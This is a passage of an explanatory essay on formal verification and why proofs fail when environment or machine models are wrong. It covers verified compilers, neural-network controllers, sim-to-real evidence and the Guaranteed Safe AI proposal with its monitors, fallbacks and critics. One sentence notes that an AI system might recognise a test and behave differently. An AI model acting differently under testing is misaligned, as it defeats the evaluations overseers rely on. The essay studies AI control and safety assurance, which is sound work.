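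*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, 2011) tested compilers on randomly generated programs. Every ordinary compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code. Testing CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, for about six years of processor time found no wrong code from the verified part. The tests did find errors in parts that the proof did not cover, as well as instructions with a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor had left out the size limit, so this was a machine-model gap. It was harmless because the next tool in the chain rejected the instructions.

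A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and must agree on the data they store. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or produce wrong answers. None was in the communication protocols that the developers had proved correct.

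| Where the bugs were | Number | Which part of the guarantee failed |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 | Mostly the machine model |
| Specifications | 3 | The statement of what the system should do |
| Verification tools | 2 | The proof |

Verdi's connecting code, for example, read a saved copy of the data when a server restarted. If the operating system failed to open the file for any reason, the code behaved as if no copy existed, and data could be lost. The proof had assumed that reading a file gives back what the program wrote to it. Chapar's proof assumed that the network would not deliver the same message twice, which real networks sometimes do. That assumption belongs to the machine model if the system includes its network, and to the environment model if it doesn't.

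Most of these faults are on the machine side, the reverse of the accident records, probably for two reasons. First, a distributed database has very simple surroundings, and its owners' requirements mostly concern stored data and depend little on the world outside the machine. Second, Fonseca's team looked for bugs by reading and running programs, which could not have revealed that a customer needed something else or that a sensor would drift. The study shows that the machine model needs attention even after a proof, especially where verified code meets unverified code, but not that the machine-model gap is the larger one for a system that acts on the physical world.

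AI systems can now write both a program and its proof, and early experience fits the same pattern. In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a data compression library that AI agents had written and verified in the proof assistant Lean, by feeding it huge numbers of malformed files. He found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the part of the library that reads archives. The runtime error was a machine-model gap. The crash was an ordinary bug outside the guarantee, because the archive reader had no proof at all. As proofs become easier to produce, engineers will be able to verify more code, including such readers and runtimes. In the formula for the chance of harm, that reduces the terms for the proof and for the machine's software layers, but it does not change the environment term.

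### Where the effort went

The accident records include only the failures that engineers did not prevent, and engineers had not worked equally hard on both gaps. Chip makers test every processor, memory corrects its own errors, and critical systems carry spare computers. MacKenzie was puzzled that so few people had died from software errors, given how many errors programs contain. He thought the reason was almost certainly that designers believed computers were dangerous, and so kept them away from the most critical functions or surrounded them with mechanical interlocks and backups. He feared that growing confidence would lead people to drop these precautions and that deaths would then rise. A designer who cites the accident records to justify spending less on hardware would likewise be dropping the precautions that helped keep the numbers low.

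The large share of failures that came from the surroundings may likewise reflect neglect as well as difficulty. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the panel to show a rate of descent as four digits, which pilots are unlikely to confuse with an angle. This simple change repaired a gap between model and world, and someone could have made it before the crash by watching pilots use the panel. Prokop judged, admittedly with hindsight, that only nine of the 55 aerospace incidents arose from things that a project could not reasonably have discovered in advance. Those nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Many would dispute including them, since engineers know that such sensors fail. If they are right, even fewer of these incidents were unforeseeable, and people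 could often have discovered in advance the kind of unexpected situation that Barwise called an "ever present danger".

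## Neural networks that sense and act: how well can their surroundings be modelled?

The assumption that failed on the F-22 was that longitude changes smoothly, and the one that failed on the lunar lander was that the height of the ground does. Each fits in a sentence, which an engineer could have read and questioned. A neural network that steers by camera depends on assumptions about what the camera will show, and nobody knows how to write those down as sentences. Researchers instead use models learned from example images, which makes the assumptions much harder to check.

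A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. Some proofs cover only the network, showing that its output has a certain property for every input in some range. Others cover the whole loop, in which the sensors take a reading, the network outputs an action, the vehicle moves and the sensors take another reading. This difference is much like Barwise's distinction between a correct program and a correct system.

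### Collision avoidance from a few measurements

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. That network scores five options (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

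In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with 0. If we knew which units were passing their number on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To prove a property, the Reluplex program searches for an input that violates it. If the search rules out every combination, no such input exists. The program lets units break their rule temporarily, repairs them one by one, and considers both cases only for units that keep needing repair. Often it had to consider both cases for only about a tenth of the units.

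| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "no turn" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "no turn" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "no turn" (two versions) | 42 each | Held |
| With a near aircraft approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held |
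| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is that or "no turn" | 1 | Failed |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Held |

The 35 failures came from a fault in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers decided this was acceptable. The last failure listed was a real disagreement with the original table of advice, to be corrected by retraining. The proofs also have a small weakness on the machine side, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic. It kept checking the accumulated error, but Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

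None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A network may always advise a turn when another aircraft is ahead, but advise it too late. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the whole control loop. They made favourable assumptions about the environment: sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each instruction at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

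They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these into about 1.27 million groups. For each group they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether their advice would have led from there to the near-collision. They repeated this step until no earlier position fitted or they reached a starting point outside the system's range. They rounded positions, headings and speeds before giving them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite.

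Bak and Tran found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when replayed without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back. The networks failed under the assumptions most favourable to them, so neither a faulty computer nor a wrong environment model was to blame. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, they proved the system safe in 32 minutes, using 3.7 million cases, but they found another collision at 964 feet a second. The proof covers only networks that receive rounded inputs, so a real aircraft would have to round them too.

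The method runs the networks without analysing the arithmetic inside them, so it also avoids the rounding problem in Reluplex. The assumptions about the other aircraft are harder to remove, since real pilots turn and real sensors make errors. But turn rates and sensor errors are physical quantities, so an engineer can replace "flies straight" with "turns by at most 3 degrees a second" and compare that limit with radar records. An earlier analysis of a simpler collision avoidance system allowed for sensor error, inexact turns and slow pilots.

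### No formula for a runway

The tank's model could relate each reading to the true level with a maximum error of 1 cm, but no single number relates a camera image to the scene in front of it. There are 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades, and nearly all of them look like static. A rule stating which ones could show a runway would have to cover worn paint, shadows, skid marks and wet concrete.

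Pedestrians are even harder to model because they carry umbrellas, push prams and stand half hidden behind vans. People recognise them anyway but can't state the rule they use, so engineers train networks on labelled examples instead of writing a program. For the same reason, there is no complete specification to prove such a network against. Engineers can avoid defining a pedestrian by requiring the car to keep its distance from every object, but the environment model still has to connect the objects on the road with the images that reach the network.

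*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses another neural network to make this connection. Its example is a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres a second, with a camera on its right wing. The controller uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

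The researchers took 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, cropped them and reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) gives the original size as 200 by 360 pixels in colour, so the reduction is from 216,000 numbers to 128. They then trained an image generator against a second network that tried to tell its images from the simulator's. Verification software could not handle this generator, so they trained a simpler one to imitate it. The proof went as follows:

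1. Connect the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128: the aircraft's position across the runway, its heading, and two extra numbers that stand for everything else that changes the image, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.
2. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
3. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could choose for any image the generator can produce there.
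4. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next.
5. Follow these moves from cell to cell.

The fourth step is ordinary geometry. For instance, an aircraft rolling at 5 metres a second at 6 degrees to the centreline drifts sideways at about half a metre a second.

Sydney Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. They also proved that an aircraft initially heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

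### What the taxiing proof assumes about real images

Including the generator in W means assuming that, at any given position and heading, it can produce whatever image the camera shows there. The proof would also work under the weaker assumption that the controller steers within the range calculated for the generated images. Sydney Katz and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the generated images. To measure how well these match the originals, they found the closest generated image to each of the 10,000 training images.

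The closest images were similar but generally not identical, so the strong statement is false even for the images that the generator learned from. In the worst mismatch, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly different. The weaker statement may still be true, but the similarity of the images doesn't prove it, because a small change to an image can greatly change a network's output. Earlier researchers had found sequences of image noise that made a taxiing network steer the aircraft off the runway.

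The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. The simple generator imitates a larger one, which imitates the simulator, which imitates the runway. The study measured how well the generated images match the simulator's, but not how well the simulator matches the real runway. It also left other weather and times of day for future work.

The researchers also changed the generator during the proof. It often produced images with odd defects when its two extra inputs were at their extremes, so they reduced the range of both from ±1 to ±0.8. This was sensible if no real camera produces such images, and it hardly affected the match with the training images. But it also meant that the proof relied on a stronger assumption about real images.

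More recent work on cameras is often limited to simulation too. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) also replaces the camera with a learned model, and tests the method on one simulated braking system and three standard simulated control tasks. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) acknowledges that its verified controllers would need further guarantees about the step from simulation to reality.

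### How much should the model allow?

For the tank, designers could make W safer by allowing for a faster inflow, but this requires a larger margin. On a road, this approach soon stops working. If the model lets other drivers do anything, one of them could swerve into the car at the last moment, so every proof of safety fails. Assuming that drivers always keep to their lanes makes the proof possible, but the assumption is false. Engineers can instead assign probabilities to what other drivers do, but they have to estimate these from data, and the estimates may be wrong.

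People modelling a car's surroundings may not know which quantities to include. The number of road users changes from minute to minute, some are out of sight, and the car's sensors don't measure everything that affects it, such as how slippery the leaves on the road are. People's behaviour is especially hard to model, as Barwise said of computer users. A model built from recordings of drivers depends on which drivers the researchers recorded and which features of their behaviour they chose to describe.

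*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) allows for errors in estimated probabilities. Its example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. If a detector finds the obstacle in 95 of 100 images, its true success rate could be as low as about 90%, by the usual calculation for 95% confidence, so the model also includes rates below 95%. This allowance shrinks with more images. But the images in the realistic test came from CARLA, a driving simulator, so adding more of them gives a more precise estimate only of how the detector performs in CARLA.

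Large AI models that learn to predict how a scene will develop could serve as environment models. Zou (2026) writes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that they predict very well but usually do not include the assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in fog without showing how the risk changes when fog degrades a particular car's sensors. A model that predicts well on average can also miss rare events, which matter most to a safety proof.

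Another option is to keep the camera out of the proof. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) limits its proof to a small safety module that reads distances from a laser scanner. The proof covered 77.1% of the module's possible inputs. On a real robot, it depends on the scanner being properly calibrated, an assumption that an engineer can write down and test, like the one about the tank's sensor.

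### Measuring the mismatch

Researchers can measure how wrong a network's estimates are even if nobody can describe every image. Suppose they record the largest error in each of 99 runs. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. This method, called *conformal prediction*, gives an error bound that can be used in a proof, like the sensor's 1 cm in the tank's proof.

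*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) refined the method by setting separate bounds for different positions, because a camera may be accurate in one place and poor in another. In one test, a network estimated the position of a car on a hill from blurred images. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs, using half to set the bounds and half to check them. Depending on the settings, the errors stayed within the bounds in 94.7% to 96.1% of the check runs, close to the intended 95%. The tightest result took 256 hours to compute. In about one run in twenty, the error exceeds the bound and the proof doesn't apply. The 95% rate also depends on new runs resembling the old ones.

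In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine a minimum chance of success, if the perception model is right, with a degree of confidence that the model fits a new environment. In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. Under the model, the agent was guaranteed to succeed in at least 58% of runs. In four tests under unchanged conditions, every run succeeded, and the confidence that the model fitted was between 65% and 78%. When the researchers shifted the position estimates enough to reduce the success rate to 50.5% or less, the confidence fell to zero in all ten tests.

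These were large shifts, and the team left out smaller ones because it could not be certain whether the model still covered them. The overall confidence figure is also a median over all positions, so nearly half of them could fit worse than it suggests, and a poor fit at a single position could be enough to cause an accident.

Some work described as measuring the difference between simulation and reality does not involve a real machine. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compared a simple mathematical model of a wheeled robot with a detailed simulator, which they assumed to be close to reality. A controller from earlier work, designed to allow for a difference between the two but not for the simulator's random disturbances, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new method measures the average difference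 at many sampled states and adds an allowance for the states between them. This is useful for moving a controller from a simple model to a better one, but moving it to the physical robot still depends on the assumption that the simulator is close to reality.

Trials on physical robots show why that step needs its own evidence. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three trained controllers for a robot arm in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs for each combination. Success rates in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For the rate of safety violations, the correlation was 0.09, or practically none. The simulator reproduced the behaviour behind some violations, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but it did not predict how often they happened. Chance may explain part of this, since 30 runs are too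 few to measure rare events well, but a simulator that predicts success accurately may still predict safety poorly.

Simulation can still reduce the number of real trials needed. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm on 60 objects both physically and in simulation, then simulated up to 700 more. Their method uses the paired results to correct the simulated average. For example, if the simulated scores averaged 0.70 and the real scores on the paired objects were 0.10 lower than the simulated ones, the corrected estimate would be 0.60. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. For another controller, simulated and real results were uncorrelated, and the simulations did not help. Extra simulations also cannot narrow the interval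 indefinitely, because measuring the correction requires real trials.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) derives limits showing that a larger gap between simulator and reality can also increase the amount of real data needed to certify a controller as safe. Its experiments, however, used a second simulator in place of the real world.

### What a clean test record can establish

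The rule used earlier for chips, that N error-free hours put the error rate below about 3/N per hour, also applies to real-world runs. Suppose each run has the same chance p of revealing a mismatch between model and surroundings, independently of the others. The chance that n runs reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

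| Real runs without a mismatch | 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate | Time for one robot at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 weeks |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 57 years |

A single mismatch raises the bound to about 4.7/n. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot made 500 real runs in a laboratory laid out like its simulator. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. If the safety rate counts whole runs, four of the 500 were unsafe, and the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 1.8%. That is good evidence about this laboratory, but the bound is far too high for an aircraft.

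Testing more robots at once could shorten the 57 years, but not as easily as testing more chips shortens a chip test. A hundred robots in one warehouse on the same afternoon share the same light, floor and staff, so a model that is wrong about the floor is wrong for all of them. Their runs are not independent, and 100 of them may provide little more evidence than one. Simulated runs are no substitute either, because a simulation can leave out part of the world, as the simulated sky left out the Moon.

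A system can have a serious fault even when a bound on its collision rate is correct. Bak and Tran also tested the collision avoidance networks with random simulated encounters, in batches of 1.5 million. For aircraft that started at different altitudes, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so about 93 batches in 100 would contain none. An engineer who ran one of those 93 could correctly conclude that the rate was below two in a million. But the rate depends on how the encounters are chosen, and Bak and Tran drew them evenly from the whole range of speeds and directions. Even in 150 million runs, the collisions involved slow aircraft, none faster than 343 feet a second, whereas the backwards search had found a collision at 964. Where real traffic often produces the dangerous combinations, collisions would be more frequent than the bound suggests.

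The bound fails when conditions change. Suppose a robot completes 300 clean runs in dry weather, and then a tenth of its work takes place in rain, where the camera model is wrong half the time. The overall mismatch rate could be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, almost six times the 1% bound. If a share d of future runs takes place in untested conditions, the lowest bound that n clean runs can support is (1 − d) × 3/n + d. With d at 1%, even three million clean runs leave a bound slightly above 1%. A runtime monitor may detect rain, but the earlier runs don't show how the robot will behave in it. Retraining the network has a similar effect even in dry weather, because the new controller may steer the robot into places the old one never reached.

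## Guarantees designed to survive an inexact environment model

A robot's safe record in dry weather is weak evidence of how it will behave in rain, and nobody can test it in every condition it will meet. Some researchers therefore want guarantees that do not need an exact model of the environment. These guarantees would tolerate harmless errors in the model, or rely on the system to detect an error before it causes damage.

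### What Guaranteed Safe AI guarantees

The best-known plan of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds, and a system might recognise a test and behave differently. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% a decade once engineers had a better theory.

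Their design has three components. An environment model describes how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, so it corresponds to the tank's R, not its S. A verifier checks the AI system, or each action it proposes, against the other two. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works internally, as long as the verifier blocks whatever it cannot show to be safe.

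An appendix gives a formal definition, which applies to the tank as follows:

- A policy, π, chooses the next action (open or close the valve) on the basis of all earlier observations and actions.
- An environment model, m, takes a state of the world (the water level) and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
- The specification assigns every pair of π and m a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the tank never overflows.
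- The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

All four are mathematical objects, so a controller paired with an absurd model, such as one in which water never rises, could meet this definition. The main text adds that the model should cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, allow too much rather than too little. But the verifier works inside the model, so it cannot check whether the model does this. The verifier's number is therefore guaranteed to apply to the real tank only when the surroundings stay within what m allows and the physical machine carries out π.

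A guarantee under this definition can be weaker than the word suggests. It can be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that would become exact if the computer could run forever. Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked when it stops.

The proposal also covers hardware, because people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the machines that run them. It includes building up from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof based on physics. Like the proofs about VIPER, these would still depend on the manufactured chip matching its description.

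### A model that allows more than reality does

Formal methods researchers have a standard way to reason safely from an inexact model. A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Let Real be the set of all histories that the actual system could produce, Model the set of histories that the model allows, and Safe the set of histories in which the requirement holds. The argument has three lines:

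1. Real ⊆ Model (every real history is among the model's histories).
2. Model ⊆ Safe (every history in the model is safe).
3. Therefore Real ⊆ Safe.

The tank's W already works like this. It bounds the water's rise at 2 cm a second without predicting the actual rate. The verifier proves the second line, but the first line is a claim about the world, which the new pump made false.

Nobody can list every real history, so engineers compare the model with the system one step at a time. Suppose the model records the water level in whole centimetres, rounded down. From 90.4 cm, the water can rise to any level up to 92.4 cm in a second, so the model must allow moves from 90 to 90, 91 and 92. If the model starts in a state that matches the real one, and has a matching move for every real move, it can keep matching the real tank for any number of seconds. If the designers leave out the move from 90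 to 92, the model is unsound, even if it predicts the level well on average.

An obvious way to make the first line more likely is to have the model allow more. For the tank, with a sensor error of 1 cm, the proof needs a threshold no higher than 99 − 2r, where r is the fastest rise that the model allows, so allowing a faster rise lowers this limit.

| Fastest rise allowed (cm per second) | Highest threshold the proof permits (cm) |
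|---|---|
| 2 | 95 |
| 4.5 | 90 |
| 20 | 59 |
| 40 | 19 |
| 50 | −1 |

If the designers allow for an inflow of 20 cm a second and the real inflow stays at 2, the valve shuts when the water is between 58 and 64 cm, so more than a third of the tank is always empty. If they allow for 50 cm a second, no threshold works. Even an empty tank gives a reading of at least −1 cm, so the computer would send the close command at its first reading.

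Faster equipment can reduce the harm from errors in the environment model, provided that the designers use the extra speed to widen the margin. If the computer took ten readings a second and the valve shut in a tenth of a second, the water would have a tenth of the time to rise. The highest threshold for an inflow of 50 cm a second would then be 89 cm.

It is harder to say what could justify the first line. Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models by how much safety they would give. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and above those are models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Even such a proof would not rule out a stronger pump, because the laws of physics allow pumps of any ordinary strength. To rule one out, somebody still has to find out what feeds the tank and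 keep that knowledge up to date.

### Sets of probabilities

Some dangers are possible but so rare that designers cannot sensibly build for them. For example, a burst water main might raise the water level in the tank by 60 cm a second. If the model allows this, safety cannot be proved, but leaving it out makes the model unsound.

The model can instead include the probability of such a surge. Suppose the engineers estimate it at 1 in 10,000 on any day. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one surge is then about 0.3%. But their estimate may be wrong. With *imprecise probabilities*, the model contains a set of probability distributions, and the verifier has to use the worst of them. If the set includes every daily chance from 0 to 1 in 1,000, the bound for 30 days rises to about 3%. This bound holds even if the chance changes from day to day, as long as it stays within that range. The logic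 is the same as for histories, except that the set must now contain the true distribution.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. At the tank, the attendant might prop the valve open, and no threshold is safe against that. The designers must either assume that it won't happen or install a second valve out of the attendant's reach.

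Engineers can also assign probabilities to several models and update them as they collect data. Suppose they start with a 50% probability that the inflow never surges and a 50% probability that it surges on one day in a hundred. After 300 days without a surge, which would happen only 4.9% of the time under the second model, the probability they assign to that model should fall to 4.7%. The chance of a surge tomorrow is then 1% of 4.7%, or about 1 in 2,100. But a possibility they didn't include, such as the utility replacing the pump next spring, still has zero probability however much data they collect.

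A commenter in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that this kind of caution achieves little by itself, since the hard part is predicting the world at all. Suppose an AI system writes software, and the model has to rule out hidden security flaws. If the model can't tell safe code from flawed code, a cautious verifier will block all of it. The objection is sound, and the tank shows the same effect at 50 cm a second. A cautious verifier blocks whatever the model can't show to be safe, so this approach is practical only where people already know a good deal.

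### Detecting the error in time

Because the environment model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor. While the AI system runs, the monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows and disables the system if the two disagree.

Under W, the water in the tank rises by at most 2 cm between readings, and each reading may be off by up to 1 cm in either direction. The readings can therefore rise by at most 4 cm in one second and 6 cm in two, and any larger rise proves that W is false. Suppose the stronger pump, at 5 cm a second, is running from the moment the tank starts to fill. After two seconds the water has risen 10 cm and the readings have risen by at least 8 cm, so the monitor raises the alarm. The valve is shut by the time the water reaches 15 cm, whereas without the monitor the pump could have flooded the tank.

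But suppose the pump speeds up just after a reading of slightly under 90 cm, when the true level is slightly under 91. A second later the readings have jumped by at least 5 cm, and the monitor correctly raises the alarm. By then the water is already at 96 cm, and it reaches 101 before the valve shuts. The monitor helps only if detecting the error and responding to it together take less time than the harm takes to occur.

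The error must also show up in the readings. If the sensor sticks at 50 cm, its readings still fit W, because W allows the water to stand still, and the tank fills and overflows without an alarm. A second sensor of a different type would reveal the fault. Monitoring a camera is much harder, since nobody has a list of the images that the model rules out.

### A fallback that does not share the error

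After an alarm, the system has to do something safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't simply be switched off while the car is moving. They want a trustworthy backup that brings the car to a safe state. The backup has a more modest specification than the main system and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For instance, it might have to stop the car without hitting anything, but not reach the destination.

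A backup's assumptions must hold when the main model fails. The fallback on the lunar lander Hakuto-R was to ignore the altimeter if its reading jumped suddenly, on the assumption that the altimeter was broken. That assumption was false when the lander flew over a crater, and ignoring the altimeter was disastrous.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, gives an example of a design that uses a fallback continuously. In this "black-box simplex" architecture, an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler one could still keep it safe. Suppose an AI system decides when to fill the tank, perhaps to use cheap electricity. It is allowed to keep the valve open while the reading is at most 95 cm. If it keeps filling for one more second and the simple controller then takes a second to shut the valve, the water reaches at most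 95 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 100 cm. Nobody needs to prove anything about the AI system itself, however large it is.

But the rescue calculation uses the same limit of 2 cm a second. With the new pump, the water would reach 95 + 1 + 2 × 5 = 106 cm. The design therefore protects the tank against a bad decision by the AI system, but not against a false environment model. A drainpipe just below the rim would give better protection, because it does not depend on the sensor, the computer or the valve. It would work at any inflow the pipe can carry, unless leaves blocked it.

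The earlier invented example can be used to estimate roughly how much these layers achieve. In that example, the environment model was wrong with probability 10⁻² in a year and the machine model with probability 10⁻⁴. Suppose the monitor misses one error in ten, and the fallback fails in one of every twenty cases that the monitor catches. The probability of harm from the environment model falls to 10⁻² × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.00145. This is about a sevenfold improvement, but still more than 14 times the figure for the machine. To match that figure, the monitor and fallback together would have to fail in no more than one case in a hundred, in situations that nobody had foreseen.

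### Promising less time

A guarantee can also cover a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose somebody has proved that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, because that is the least chance that the model stays right throughout. If each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million, the formula gives these results:

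| Period | Lower bound on the probability of safety |
|---|---|
| One minute | 99.994% |
| One hour | 99.6% |
| One day | 91.7% |
| One week | 54.6% |
| One year | Practically zero |

Engineers have to estimate ε from experience, because the proof does not supply it. To support a figure of one in a million, they need about three million clean steps under the conditions the system will actually meet.

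The proposal is to let the system run for a short period, then shut it down or put it in a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Renewal is useful only if it brings in new information. If the verifier reuses the same model each hour without checking the tank, 24 hourly guarantees multiply to the same 91.7% as one daily guarantee. An engineer who measures the inflow before each renewal can do better, because an error can then cause harm for only an hour.

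The system also has to be in a safe state when the period ends, which is easy for a valve but hard for an aircraft in flight. Any harm has to appear quickly enough, too. Dalrymple and colleagues list among their applications an AI system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate. An hour-long guarantee would be almost worthless for that system, because the effects take years to emerge and an engineer may be unable to reverse them.

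### Has the problem only moved?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected to the whole plan despite liking formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software testing library with about a million users, and had turned down an offer to co-author the proposal. One objection was that even a small modern AI model has billions of weights, far too many for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantee concerns what the AI system proposes to do, which the verifier checks from outside. This settles the objection for designs in which the AI system's actions must pass the verifier before they take effect.

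A deeper objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that with an environment model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches the world. The proposal contains two answers. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, and might have saved the first Ariane 5. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, so Hatfield-Dodds is right on the main point.

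The second answer is that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof needs a model that covers every course of events the system might set off, while a planner needs a model that is right about only one and can correct mistakes along the way.

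Andrew Dickson argued similarly in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a precise enough symbolic description of the physical world. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both used the example of a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. The idea came from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), an earlier and bolder paper that called mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI with general, human-like abilities. Dickson thought that predicting a new virus's effects would take a simulation of an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds said the proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

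The two published replies differ. Ammann proposes a sound overapproximation, a test that would block every virus able to infect people, along with some useful gene therapies. The test would show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, which answers the claim that only a whole-body simulation would do, though Ammann accepts that the test is too hard for now. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want such machines to refuse DNA for making toxic chemicals too, and these can poison people without any virus entering a cell.

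In a comment under Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro replied to the talk that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. He wrote that the machine was never meant to work out which DNA is safe. This is feasible, but it changes the requirement. Whether the DNA is safe now depends on the board's judgement, and researchers must wait for approval of any new sequence. The remaining difficulty is preventing tampering with the machine, which is mostly a machine-model problem.

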